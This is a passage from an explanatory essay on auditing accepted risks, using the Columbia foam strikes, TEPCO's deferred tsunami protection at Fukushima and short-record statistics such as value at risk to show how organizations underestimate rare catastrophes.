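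The scenario counts as unmitigated under the sorting rule. Hazard Report 37 covered damage to the heat shield from tank foam, and Columbia would have survived if engineers had stopped the shedding, as the specifications required. Managers waived that requirement by accepting the risk. The record of the foam loss on STS-112 alone would count as underscored, because the lower label allowed flights to continue.

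### What the managers believed

By 2003, most managers thought of foam strikes as a maintenance problem. Foam damaged tiles, technicians replaced them, and the main consequence was extra time between flights. The managers had some grounds for this view, since foam is light, orbiters had come home after more than a hundred launches, and NASA had budgeted for replacing tiles from the start.

But people inside the program knew more than that. On January 22, with Columbia in orbit, Ham asked two colleagues whether they could say that foam was too light to cause dangerous damage. Lambert Austin, who headed the Integration Office, answered within six hours with a reply that began "NO". He explained that reviews since the start of the program had repeatedly been unable to rule out a catastrophe from debris. He listed the panels on the wing's leading edge among the most critical areas.

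Calvin Schomburg, whom managers treated as the heat shield expert, also wrote that day that a big enough piece of foam could destroy the vehicle if it hit one of the 200 to 400 critical tiles among the 23,000 on the underside. He expected nothing worse than gouges across two or three tiles, because earlier strikes of this size had caused that kind of damage. His expertise was in tiles, though, and the foam had hit a wing panel made of a different material.

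The evidence about those panels was thin. Engineers had fired small cylinders of ice at them in 1984, and the team assessing Columbia's damage extrapolated from those results, reasoning that foam was less dense. For the tiles, the team used a computer model that engineers had checked against pieces of up to three cubic inches. The investigators estimated that the foam that hit Columbia had 400 times that volume. The model predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the tile was thick, but the engineers discounted the result because the model usually overestimated damage from small pieces.

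After the accident, investigators had foam fired at wing panels. The damage ranged from cracks to a 16-by-17-inch hole, according to Spaceflight Now. The panels were much tougher than their specification, so managers were right to think the wing could survive more than a dropped penny. They didn't know how much more, but they could have found out by testing before October 2002.

Better evidence about tiles had existed since 1990, when Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance per flight of losing an orbiter through tile failure. They attributed about 40% of that risk, or 1 in 2,500, to debris, and found that 15% of the tiled area accounted for about 85% of the total. Their data were limited, and their study did not settle the question of the wing panels. But a manager could have openly accepted a risk of 1 in 2,500, a number others could dispute. The investigators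 thought NASA had never made full use of the study.

Without pictures of the wing, engineers could not prove that the shuttle was safe or unsafe. During the flight, they asked three times for pictures from military cameras, and managers let the requests drop. The investigators concluded that managers had required the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe.

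### Acceptance without support elsewhere in the program

Foam was one of many risks the shuttle program had accepted. The program listed 4,222 critical items whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. Managers had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, which let the shuttle fly with parts that nobody could redesign or replace. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that more than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

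Investigators also found that many of the program's hazard reports rested on phrases such as "believed" or "based on experience from previous flights". The second phrase is circular when the previous flights took place only because somebody had accepted the same hazard. For example, the shuttle's safe flights in 1992 made the risk look acceptable in 1993.

NASA's data made the pattern of foam strikes hard to see. Staff entered a strike in the main problem database only if managers had declared it an anomaly, so any strike they downgraded was missing from the trend data. NASA also required a hazard report to be reviewed when engineers changed the design or replaced a component, but it had no process for updating the report after an anomaly such as a foam strike.

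Responsibility was divided as well. The tank project dealt with the tank and the orbiter project with the tiles, while responsibility for foam that came off the tank and hit the orbiter was shared. From 2001 the shuttle program no longer required its contractor Boeing to analyze hazards across the whole shuttle. NASA's safety staff might have filled the gap, but they depended on the program for much of their funding.

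### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she used the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly taking a gamble.

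The pattern starts when something violates the design without causing a disaster. Engineers examine the damage, conclude that the vehicle can tolerate it, and recommend flying while they work on a fix. That decision sets a precedent, so they treat the next similar event as expected behavior. When a slightly worse event also ends safely, it too becomes part of normal experience. The investigators compared this body of experience to an elastic waistband because it kept stretching to fit larger deviations.

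Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in Challenger's booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to reach them, but it eroded them on several flights. NASA and the contractor, Morton-Thiokol, came to see the erosion as an acceptable risk, partly because each joint had a backup ring. After a launch in January 1985 that followed three very cold nights, engineers found that gas had reached the second ring. They wanted data on how cold affected the seals, but the work had low priority because they thought such cold was unlikely to return to Florida. Similar cold came a year later, on the eve of Challenger's launch. In the month before the accident, NASA had closed out the joint problem in its reporting system.

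The foam loss on STS-112 had a similar role. It was the most serious warning in years, but it caused no major damage, and managers deferred the work that might have explained it.

The comparison with Challenger has limits, which the Columbia investigators partly acknowledged. Before Challenger, booster engineers documented their growing alarm, and Thiokol's engineers recommended delaying the launch. The investigators found no such record about foam, so an auditor looking for worried memos in 2002 would probably have found few. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, had compared flying with known problems to Russian roulette. The Columbia investigators thought this was fair only in hindsight, since managers judged each flight separately and didn't believe they were risking lives.

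Normalization is also too easy to diagnose after an accident. Every shuttle flight produced anomalies, and NASA rightly accepted many of them, so an auditor cannot use the idea to identify which familiar problem is dangerous. It is still a reason to look closely at any problem that managers have repeatedly accepted without learning anything new about it.

### Checking an accepted risk

For each accepted risk, an auditor should ask for the test or calculation behind the acceptance. If the file contains only earlier successes or someone's belief, she should report the acceptance as unsupported, even if she suspects the risk is small. If there is a test, she should compare its range with past events. In October 2002, the model for tile damage covered pieces of up to three cubic inches, and the piece of foam from STS-112 measured 240 cubic inches.

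An auditor should also ask the experts directly, in writing, whether the problem could destroy the vehicle. Ham got an answer from Austin the same day, and an auditor could have asked him the same question after STS-112, while there was still time to test a wing panel.

Next the auditor should read how staff closed each past anomaly and note whether they removed the cause or only repaired the damage. Repairs are necessary, but they don't justify closing the problem. Where staff say they fixed the cause, she should check whether the same event happened again later. The loss of a foam ramp in 1992 was a reason to reopen the 1990 explanation, and she could see that from the dates alone.

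Then she should list every office that recorded the event and compare their labels. After STS-50, the list would have shown that one office called the event an "accepted risk" and another called it "not a safety issue", so at least one office had to be wrong. She also needs to see the evidence that settled the disagreement, because agreement on a label is not enough. The offices agreed on one at the meeting of October 31, 2002, and the shuttle still flew with the same ramp.

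If an event gets a lower classification than similar past events, somebody should be able to point to what they have learned since. After STS-112, managers gave the foam loss a lower classification than earlier ones, with no new finding about foam to justify it.

Finally, the auditor should check whether the acceptance has a limit. A general acceptance of foam loss covers a piece of any size. If managers had accepted only pieces of up to three cubic inches, because they had tested nothing larger, the acceptance would have lapsed the first time a larger piece came off, and they would have had to decide again before the next launch.

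## Was the needed protection built? TEPCO and the tsunami estimate of 2008

NASA's managers accepted the foam risk in writing, so an auditor could at least ask for the evidence behind their decision. Managers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) never formally accepted the risk that a tsunami would flood the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In July 2008 they sent the question to outside experts, and the plant ran without extra protection until the tsunami came two years and seven months later.

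### Why ten meters mattered

Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 meters above the local reference level for the sea, and their seawater pumps stood at 4 meters. A reactor that has shut down still gives off heat, so it needs electricity for cooling. If the power lines failed, diesel generators were supposed to take over, but the original generators for these reactors were in the basements of the turbine buildings. They drew in air through openings on the ground floor, and TEPCO later found that most of the floodwater had entered through those openings.

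Water below 10 meters could disable the pumps, and water above 10 meters could also cut off nearly all the plant's electricity. Engineers call such a threshold a cliff edge, because a slightly higher wave does far more damage. TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew by 2006 that a tsunami above ground level would cause a total loss of power, according to *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, the report of the National Diet of Japan Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which Japan's parliament set up.

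In 2006, a trainee at TEPCO's headquarters worked out what waves of increasing height would do to reactor 5 and what protection each would require. Nobody considered the trainee's ideas seriously at the time, because staff trusted the existing design height. In its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), TEPCO admitted that some of them were still useful after the accident.

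### How the engineers arrived at 15.7 meters

In July 2002, the Japanese government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term evaluation of earthquakes off the northeastern coast. Its experts judged that an earthquake of about magnitude 8, with a large tsunami, could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench from Sanriku in the north to Boso, near Tokyo, a stretch that includes the sea off Fukushima. TEPCO's design height of about 5.7 meters came from a method the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published five months earlier, which assumed no such earthquake off Fukushima.

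TEPCO didn't raise its design height in response to the evaluation. It decided to handle the matter through the same society, which began working on probabilistic tsunami estimates in 2003.

Dealing with the 2002 evaluation became harder to put off in September 2006, when the government revised its earthquake guidelines and NISA asked operators to recheck their plants. Operators had to use the latest knowledge and consider any tsunami that could reasonably be expected during a plant's life, even one with a very low probability. According to Okuyama's reconstruction from the trial records, TEPCO's civil engineers decided around December 2007 to use the 2002 evaluation in the recheck.

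The evaluation did not include a detailed model of a fault off Fukushima, so TEPCO's engineers and a contractor took the model of an earlier earthquake off Sanriku and moved it south along the trench. In the spring of 2008 they calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters and flood the ground around reactors 1 to 4 to a depth of up to 5.7 meters. The civil engineers began planning an offshore breakwater and a seawall at the plant. TEPCO estimated that a wall would cost several tens of billions of yen, or hundreds of millions of dollars.

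### The meeting of July 31, 2008

The civil engineers worked in a department headed by Masao Yoshida, who would be in charge of the plant during the accident. Yoshida later told government investigators that academics could call an event possible as much as they liked, but that this was not enough to design for it. He described himself as "almost an amateur" in the field. His deputy, Kazuhiko Yamashita, told prosecutors that he had felt uncomfortable with the 15.7-meter figure and thought it unrealistic to build protection against it, but admitted that he had no particular scientific grounds.

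At the meeting on July 31, Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the 2002 evaluation. TEPCO would keep the old design height until the society reported its results. Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami work, testified that he "lost heart". His subordinate Toshimichi Kaneto expected the society to conclude that a tsunami of some size was possible, so he thought TEPCO would still build protection, only later. Their superior, Toshiaki Sakai, described the decision as "buying time".

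The three engineers testified in 2018, seven years after the accident, so hindsight may have affected their memories. But a company document from March 2008, months before the meeting, shows Takao warning colleagues of a tsunami of 12 to 13 meters. Yamashita's admission is also more credible because it was against his own interest.

The engineers seem to have had only two chances to discuss the tsunami risk with Muto. Sakai encouraged his staff to take up smoking so they could talk to senior people in the smoking room.

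### Thirty-one months of study

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 31, 2008 | Muto decides to ask the society for a study and keeps the old design height |
| June 2009 | TEPCO commissions the study in the month it had promised NISA its final recheck report |
| July 2009 | The civil engineers propose a team drawn from several groups; they get no agreement |
| August 2010 | TEPCO sets up a working group on tsunami protection |
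| October 2010 | The nuclear division's risk meeting considers a tsunami entry |
| March 3, 2011 | TEPCO asks government officials to change the wording of a new earthquake evaluation |
| March 7, 2011 | TEPCO explains its tsunami calculations to NISA |
| March 11, 2011 | The tsunami floods the plant |

The 2009 proposal failed because other groups wouldn't design anything without a fixed water level, and the civil engineers couldn't set one after Muto sent that question to the society. The civil engineers understood waves and walls but not reactors, so they wanted a team that could look at the whole plant. Sakai raised this with the manager responsible for the earthquake design of equipment, who asked whether busy manufacturers could really be expected to work on a problem with no fixed water level. Sakai thought the manager had a point.

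A year later, the person coordinating the issue at TEPCO worried that waiting for the society would cause further delay, and the company formed the working group. By then the final recheck report was more than a year late. According to the Diet commission, TEPCO had moved its internal deadline for the report to January 2016. NISA knew that TEPCO was putting off its response but gave no clear instruction.

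In February 2011, Takao warned Muto by email that NISA might issue instructions if the government's next earthquake evaluation was unfavorable. On March 3, TEPCO staff met the officials preparing that evaluation. The draft stated that huge tsunamis had struck the coast repeatedly, and TEPCO asked them to change it. By March 8 the officials had added that there was not enough data to tell whether such earthquakes recurred. Okuyama calls the request interference in a scientific matter. A company can reasonably ask scientists to state their uncertainty, but if it has a large interest in the answer, it should do so in public.

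TEPCO's March 7 report to NISA included the results based on the 2002 evaluation, almost three years after its engineers had calculated them. NISA officials said they might issue some kind of directive but required nothing immediately.

### What TEPCO's risk tables contained

TEPCO also had a company-wide risk process, with much the same parts as the registers in the earlier cases. TEPCO's *安全文化・リスク管理面での取り組み* (2012), an account of its safety culture and risk management, describes the process. In a risk table, departments listed anything that could obstruct the company's goals and ranked each risk by impact and likelihood. A Risk Management Committee, set up in 2004, reviewed the most serious risks. In June 2007 the nuclear division added its own risk meeting, chaired by a deputy head of the division. Muto held that rank when he postponed the seawall.

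The tsunami entry discussed in October 2010 concerned research into the Jogan tsunami of 869. If new findings were accepted, the authorities might tighten their standards and TEPCO might have to do construction work. The table below compares this entry with an invented one that the 2008 calculation would have supported.

| Field | TEPCO's entry, October 2010 | Entry based on the 2008 calculation |
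|---|---|---|
| Scenario | New findings lead to stricter standards and required works | Water rises above 10 meters and floods the generators |
| Consequence | Lower output, tighter power supply, higher fuel bills, cost of the works | Loss of cooling, meltdown, release of radiation |
| Likely treatment | Follow the research and talk to the regulator | Watertight rooms, portable generators, a seawall |

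The Diet commission called this way of thinking a distortion of risk management. It found that TEPCO worried that preparing for a severe accident might force it to shut down reactors or weaken its position in court, and did not treat harm to local residents' health as the risk. New tsunami research should have raised the company's estimate of the likelihood of a flood, but TEPCO interpreted it as raising the impact on its business. A risk manager following that logic would respond to bad news about tsunamis by trying to limit its effect on the regulations.

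TEPCO's own description of the entry confirms the part about output and cost but does not mention lawsuits. In its 2013 plan, however, TEPCO admitted that staff had feared how acknowledging the need for more protection against severe accidents would affect a lawsuit seeking to cancel the plant's permit.

The nuclear division's risk table also listed the regulation of severe-accident measures as a risk. In 2012, TEPCO said this meant badly designed rules that would not make plants safer. But in 2013 it wrote that it had strongly opposed making such measures compulsory because the authorities might demand costly ones. The later explanation is more believable because it is less flattering to the company.

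In 2010, a director could have read both the table and the plant's design basis without learning that engineers had calculated a tsunami that would flood the plant. The company's best defense of the table is that it was not meant to cover reactor safety. TEPCO's account says the division's risk meeting assumed that everyday safety management already covered it, and the Diet commission gives a similar explanation. The danger of flooding would then belong in the design basis, but TEPCO had put off changing the tsunami height there until the society finished its study.

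Under the sorting rule, the risk table and the engineering record give different results. The flood was absent from the risk table, much as a blowout was absent from BP's register at Macondo. The 2008 calculation counts as an entry in the engineering record because TEPCO made it for a recheck that required a response. In that record, the scenario was unmitigated. NISA treated the recheck as the operators' voluntary work, which somewhat weakens the duty to respond, though TEPCO had set its own deadline for the recheck. An auditor should report both results, because a better table would not have kept the water out, and staff could still have recorded the next danger as a cost after building a seawall.

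### TEPCO's defense

In June 2012, TEPCO answered the charge that it had foreseen the tsunami and done nothing. In *津波対策と津波試算の位置付け等* (2012), it described the 2008 figure as a trial calculation under hypothetical conditions, made to help staff discuss how to handle the evaluation. TEPCO said that neither the evaluation nor the research on the Jogan tsunami contained enough information for a firm estimate, and that the employees involved had thought a tsunami that high would not occur.

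TEPCO also defended its decision to consult the society. The society had produced the standard method for Japanese nuclear plants, and building protection on a basis nobody else accepted might have delayed the review of TEPCO's recheck. The government's own disaster council had not used a fault model off Fukushima. TEPCO argued that it had taken the initiative by asking a third party to settle a question on which the authorities offered no criteria.

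This argument is serious, and the 2011 earthquake partly supports it. At magnitude 9, it broke several sections of the trench at once, which the government's earthquake experts admitted they had not anticipated. The 2008 calculation was for a smaller earthquake and did not predict the one that came, so treating its 15.7-meter estimate as a forecast that TEPCO ignored relies on hindsight.

But TEPCO went further and claimed it had been "totally unimaginable" that water would reach the main buildings, although its own engineers had calculated that outcome. They may have thought it improbable, but that is a different claim, and it would need a reason. Kaneto testified that the engineers had no technical basis for rejecting the government's evaluation, and Yamashita admitted that he had none either.

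TEPCO based its account of what staff believed on its own interviews. In its *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the government's Investigation Committee criticized the company's investigation for not resolving some contradictions between employees' statements and the physical evidence. The committee also judged that neither TEPCO nor NISA had prepared adequately for tsunamis.

TEPCO was much more candid in its 2013 reform plan. It listed four occasions when it could have considered effective protection: the 2002 evaluation, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the 2006 flooding study and the 2008 calculation. It thought waterproofing the battery rooms or preparing backup power might have prevented the worst of the accident. Staff had not pursued such measures, partly because they assumed only complete protection would satisfy local communities and regulators. They also feared that admitting any need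 for protection would lead to demands for excessive measures.

The plan proposed six reforms, including nuclear safety training for executives, a safety oversight office reporting directly to the board, and a system for engineers to propose cheap and quick improvements. Such an office could have taken the engineers' case to the board in 2008. But the plan left out the proposals managers had rejected, so it contained no lessons from them. Okuyama notes that in court filings in 2017 and 2019, TEPCO still described its earlier conduct as appropriate and reasonable. Japanese courts have since disagreed about the managers' responsibility.

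### When to wait for a study

Muto had some reason to seek more evidence about an expensive wall. If engineers built protection against every calculated hazard, they would waste money that could reduce larger risks elsewhere. Okuyama also accepts that managers may weigh costs and other opinions against a technical judgment, as long as they understand that judgment.

This example uses invented figures, apart from the rough cost of the wall. Suppose a seawall costs ¥50 billion and a three-year study has an even chance of showing that the plant doesn't need one. Waiting for the study saves ¥25 billion on average. Suppose also that a tsunami above 10 meters has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year and would cause ¥10 trillion in losses. Three more years without a wall would cost 3 × 0.001 × ¥10 trillion, or ¥30 billion, on average. The two averages are close enough that a reasonable manager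 could either build or wait.

Suppose watertight doors and portable generators cost ¥1 billion and halve the chance of a meltdown if the tsunami comes. Over the three years they would save ¥15 billion on average. Even if the tsunami were ten times less likely, they would save ¥1.5 billion, which is more than they cost, so the managers could justify buying them despite doubts about the wall.

TEPCO's managers treated these two decisions as one. The exact height of the wave mattered a great deal for the design of a wall, but much less for a spare generator on high ground. By tying all protection to the height, they delayed the cheap measures while waiting for evidence that only the expensive wall required.

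A study can also be unhelpful when no likely result would change the decision. Kaneto expected the society to call for some protection whatever it concluded about the details. If he was right, the study could only settle how much to build, and TEPCO could have started building the protection that every plausible result would require.

TEPCO called the society a third party, but the Diet commission found that the power industry had been deeply involved in producing the society's tsunami method and that the process had been opaque. The commission also accused TEPCO of using uncertainty selectively. The company cited a low estimate of how often large tsunamis occurred as a reason not to build protection, but declined to carry out a probabilistic safety assessment because it considered the method too uncertain. If the estimate was reliable enough to justify not building protection, TEPCO should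 have been willing to use it to calculate the risk.

The commission thought that once new findings pointed to a larger tsunami, TEPCO should have moved quickly to protect the plant instead of spending time seeking firmer proof. As a general rule, that goes too far, because many alarming findings turn out to be wrong, but it is much easier to defend for cheap measures against a catastrophic loss.

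### Interim protection and a deadline

For every risk under study, an auditor should look for a deadline and for interim measures that reduce the danger until the study ends. The deadline needs a default action that the organization will take if the study has produced no answer by then. Otherwise, a late study prolongs the period without protection. TEPCO could have set a deadline of June 2009, when its recheck report was due, and agreed to design for 15.7 meters if the society had not given a lower figure by then.

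She should apply the test only to risks whose consequences are serious enough for the board, since a large organization may be studying hundreds of minor ones. If staff tell her no interim protection is possible, she should ask whether they have considered partial measures. At TEPCO she could have requested the trainee's 2006 work, which matched protective measures to different wave heights. If nothing would help, the organization can reduce or stop the activity, or a named executive can accept the risk in writing until the deadline. Muto in effect accepted the risk, but set no end date.

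Next she should trace the history of the question. An auditor at TEPCO in October 2010 would have found that the company had taken the 2002 evaluation to the Society of Civil Engineers years earlier, sent it there again in 2008, and then taken more than ten months to commission the study. She would also have found that the date for the final recheck report had slipped by more than six years. Each delay may have had a good explanation, but together they would have justified asking the board to set a date itself.

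Before a study starts, the auditor should ask its sponsor to write down the possible results and what the organization would do after each. If the organization would do the same thing in every case, it shouldn't wait for the study. The auditor should also ask who chose the experts and who pays them.

Interim protection can become an excuse for delay, because the wall looks less urgent once the doors are in place. The register should therefore give the interim measure an expiry date and keep the original risk open, with its score before the measure still visible. Staff should also test the measure, because a portable generator gives little protection if nobody has practiced connecting it in the dark, with the roads blocked by debris.

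## How long a record do the estimates rest on?

TEPCO kept a design tsunami height of 5.7 meters while it waited for its study. Engineers had derived that height from past earthquakes, and their records for the sea off Fukushima went back about four centuries. UBS had estimated its trading risk from five years of market prices. Neither period included anything like the disaster that followed, so the methods produced low estimates.

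### How the engineers chose an earthquake

The method is in the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002). For earthquakes along the trench, engineers followed roughly these steps:

1. Divide the sea floor into regions and find the largest tsunami on record in each.
2. Model the fault that caused it, and adjust the model until the calculated wave heights match those recorded along the coast.
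3. Assume that the largest future earthquake in each region will be about as big as the largest past one.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with the fault in slightly different positions and at different depths and angles, and keep the highest wave at the plant.
5. Add the average high tide, and check that the result exceeds every past tsunami there.

The fourth step provided a safety margin, and the society reported that its design heights averaged twice the historical ones. But the engineers did not vary the earthquake's magnitude directly, so the margin covered uncertainty about how an earthquake of a given size would strike and did little to cover the possibility of a much larger one.

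The society listed eight source regions along the Japan Trench and the southern Kuril Trench to its north. The oldest earthquake on the list dates from 1677. The largest off Fukushima was a magnitude 7.9 earthquake in 1938, while the four northernmost regions had earthquakes of magnitude 8.2 to 8.6. Magnitude is logarithmic, so by the society's formula, an earthquake of magnitude 8.3 is four times the size of one of magnitude 7.9, measured by the movement of the fault. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 2011 was about 45 times the size of the 1938 one. When TEPCO's engineers moved a northern earthquake south in their calculations in 2008, their tsunami estimate rose to 15.7 meters.

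The society justified the third step by arguing that on coasts with frequent earthquakes, the largest one in each region "would have already occurred". Many seismologists agreed. The government's Investigation Committee interviewed several of them for a chapter of its report. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, the chapter, describes a generally accepted opinion that earthquakes repeat past patterns and that what had not happened before would not happen in the future.

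Kunihiko Shimazaki, who chaired a national committee on earthquake prediction, disagreed. He argued that the historical record was too short to rule out a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. He also had a physical theory of where such earthquakes occur, which he withdrew after 2011, but his argument about the short record doesn't depend on it.

The government's disaster council faced the same question between 2003 and 2006. Its staff proposed planning for earthquakes in zones where large ones had occurred, even if rarely, and postponing a decision on zones with none on record. Many members of its expert panel objected, but the panel left out the source off Fukushima for lack of scientific knowledge. The staff later explained that the council needed persuasive grounds because its choices created legal duties to prepare. TEPCO cited the council's decision in its own defense, but the decision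 was weak support because the council, like TEPCO, had relied on past earthquakes.

### The evidence from 869

The Jogan tsunami of 869 flooded the plain around Sendai, north of the plant. It left a layer of sea sand in the marsh mud, and volcanic ash that fell a few decades later helps geologists date the sand. Geologists had reported this layer by the early 1990s, a decade before the engineers published their method. They later described two older layers beneath it, which makes three great floods in about 3,000 years.

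The Geological Survey of Japan, which began its own surveys in 2004, found that in some areas the water had reached 3 to 4 kilometers inland. Imaizumi, Miyauchi and colleagues, in *Holocene Tsunami deposits along the Pacific coast, northeast Japan*, reported the same sand at Namie, a few miles north of the plant.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012) cites Japanese research that estimated that such floods occur about once every thousand years. Geologists who surveyed the coast estimated an interval of 500 to 800 years in *Challenges of anticipating the 2011 Tohoku earthquake and tsunami using coastal geology* (2012).

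The engineers' method made this evidence hard to use because it called for past tsunamis with reliable height records, and for close examination of any height from before 1896. Those requirements are sensible for checking a model, since nobody measured the waves of 869. But leaving an event out of the estimate because its height is uncertain has the same effect as assuming it never happened.

If great floods come once in a thousand years on average, a 400-year record has a 67% chance (0.999⁴⁰⁰) of containing none. The engineers would therefore probably have found no great flood in the record even if the danger was real. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expects operators to protect plants against events that may occur only once in 10,000 years. A 400-year record has a 96% chance of containing no event that rare.

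The sand deposits were a good reason to distrust the blank record, but they were not enough for TEPCO to determine how high to build a wall. Most of the evidence came from the Sendai area, and the Investigation Committee found that before 2011 the size of the Jogan tsunami at Fukushima was still uncertain.

### Five years of trading days

The simplest way to calculate value at risk uses past prices. An analyst works out what the bank's current positions would have gained or lost on each of the last 1,250 trading days, about five years, and sorts the results from worst to best. One percent of 1,250 is 12.5, so the 99% figure is roughly the loss on the thirteenth-worst day.

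Suppose the worst day in the window would have cost the bank $90 million and the thirteenth-worst $40 million. The bank reports a VaR of $40 million, and it would report the same figure if each of the twelve worst days had been ten times as bad. Even a 99.99% VaR could not exceed $90 million, because the window contains no larger loss.

This method is fair for an ordinary bad day, because a loss that happens on one day in a hundred should appear about twelve times in the window. But the engineers' tsunami record was only one twenty-fifth as long as the 10,000 years that mattered. An auditor can compare the length of any record with the typical interval between the events it is used to predict, and that ratio is more useful than the length alone.

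VaR misleads managers who treat it as a guide to a crisis. If a market crisis comes once in 25 years, a five-year window of data has an 82% chance of containing none. Because the window moves forward, a crisis's worst days begin to drop out after five years. VaR then falls, and traders can hold more under the same limit even though the market is no safer.

UBS's stress tests used the same five years of data as its VaR, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, so they did little to make up for the short window. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the real shocks were far greater than any in the tests.

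### What a blank record can support

If an event has the same chance, *p*, of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the highest rate that a record with no events doesn't rule out at the 95% level. At any higher rate, such a record would have had less than a 5% chance. When *n* is large, this limit is about 3/*n*.

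The same formula works for flights or foam losses instead of years.

| Record without a disaster | Number of trials | Highest chance consistent with it |
|---|---|---|
| No great tsunami from off Fukushima | 400 years | 0.75% a year |
| Foam losses from the left bipod ramp that NASA knew about | 4 losses | 53% per loss |
| Foam losses from that ramp that had in fact occurred before Columbia's last flight | 6 losses | 39% per loss |
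| No market crisis in a bank's data | 5 years | 45% a year |

At 0.75% a year, the chance of at least one great tsunami during a plant's 40-year life is 1 − 0.9925⁴⁰, or about 26%. Four centuries without one therefore could not rule out a risk that high.

These figures are upper limits, and the best estimate is lower. After four foam losses without a disaster, someone who had started by treating every possible probability of disaster as equally likely would put the chance of disaster at the next loss at 1 in 6. That is still alarming for a vehicle with seven people aboard.

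The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- **The chance stays the same.** Strain builds up along a fault between earthquakes, so a long quiet period may mean a higher chance next year.
- **The trials are alike.** The foam that came off in October 2002 hit a booster rocket, so it was no test of the orbiter's heat shield. That leaves at most three known losses that could have tested it, and the limit rises to at least 63%.
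- **The record is complete.** NASA had missed two foam losses, both harmless, so its true limit was lower than its own data suggested. A missing tsunami has the opposite effect, because the record was never blank.

Shuttle managers could have cited more than a hundred safe landings instead of four foam losses. A hundred safe landings put an upper limit of about 3% on the risk per flight. But the foam ramp stayed intact on most of those flights, so they are little evidence of what happens when it sheds foam. Pooling them with the flights that lost foam made the danger look smaller.

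### Would this condemn almost everything?

By this arithmetic, a new generator that has started on all four attempts could still have a 53% chance of failing the next time. No new machine could pass such a test, and neither could many old ones. In 2003, a Japanese government committee proposed that the health risk from nuclear power should not exceed about one in a million a year. An operator would need three million years without an accident to show from its record alone that it met this limit.

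Shunsuke Kondo, the engineering professor who chaired the committee, described a related argument with critics who wanted protection against the worst possible case. He told the Investigation Committee that whatever worst case the critics proposed, his side could imagine a worse one. Designers therefore need a numerical goal to know when to stop. He thought one in a million was about the limit of what people could achieve.

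Kondo was right that designers have to stop somewhere, and no sensible regulator would ban everything with a short history. But the limit applies only to claims that rest on survival alone. Engineers usually estimate very small risks by combining other evidence, such as failure rates for pumps and valves tested thousands of times. An auditor can examine that evidence. In October 2002, NASA's managers had very little such evidence about a large piece of foam striking a wing panel.

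The limit also doesn't show that an activity should stop. A 53% chance that a toaster fails is tolerable, for example. How much evidence an organization needs depends on the consequences of failure, and a test can often supply that evidence more easily than waiting.

For each catastrophic entry, an auditor can divide 3 by the number of relevant trials and compare the result with the likelihood in the register. With fewer than about 20 trials, she should use the full formula. If the register's figure is lower, she asks what other evidence accounts for the difference. The invented hospital assumed that its generator fails one start in ten. To support that from clean starts alone, staff would need 29 in a row, or about two and a half years of monthly tests. To support a rate of one in a hundred, they would need 299, or 25 years of monthly tests, so the hospital would have to use data from other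 generators of the same model.

TEPCO once estimated the chance of a tsunami above its design height at about 1 in 10,000 a year, and concluded that the risk was not high. To support that figure on its own, the historical record would have to cover about 30,000 years without such a tsunami. Nearly all of TEPCO's confidence therefore came from its model and the experts who supplied the assumptions.

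### Four ways to add evidence

| Remedy | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A longer geological record | Years of fieldwork | Some events leave no trace, and others look smaller than they were |
| Data from similar systems | Some weeks of collecting cases | People may choose the wrong comparison |
| Expert judgment | Interviews and a calculation | Experts often share the same theory and the same data |
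| A scenario that doesn't come from history | Little to write, possibly a great deal to prepare for | It has no probability, so managers can call it unrealistic |

**Longer records.** The three floods in 3,000 years give a rate of about 0.1% a year, or a 4% chance of at least one flood in 40 years. The 95% upper limit on that chance is about 10%, compared with 26% from the blank record. The longer record rules out the highest rates, but it also shows that such floods do happen, about ten times as often as the 1 in 10,000 a year used for nuclear plants.

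But even with careful geology, the surveyors underestimated the earthquake. They put the Jogan earthquake at magnitude 8.4 or larger, from a fault rupture 200 kilometers long. The source area of the 2011 earthquake extended about 500 kilometers from north to south, according to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016). The surveyors had not considered a longer rupture, partly because the coast farther north lacks the ash layer that helps identify the sand.

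Their work would still have been useful for evacuation maps, which needed only roughly the right flood area, not the right magnitude. The Geological Survey of Japan found that in Sendai and Ishinomaki, most of the area flooded in 2011 overlapped with its estimate of the area flooded in 869.

**Similar systems.** The Carnegie Endowment cites a list of twelve tsunamis in and around Japan since 1498 that reached more than 10 meters somewhere, or about one every 40 years. Few of them struck near Fukushima, and the shape of a coast can greatly amplify a wave, so the rate can't be applied directly to one plant, but it does show that such waves were a normal part of Japan's history.

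Operators could also have asked how often natural events had exceeded the design limits of other nuclear plants. The Carnegie Endowment gives three examples from before 2011, at Blayais in France in 1999, Madras in India in 2004, and TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007. If the world had around 200 nuclear sites, three cases in about 15 years is roughly one per thousand site-years, and there may have been others. All the reactors that were operating shut down safely, so exceeding a limit does not necessarily lead to a meltdown. But anyone who put the chance of exceeding a particular plant's limits at one in 10,000 a year should have been able to explain why it was a tenth of the average.

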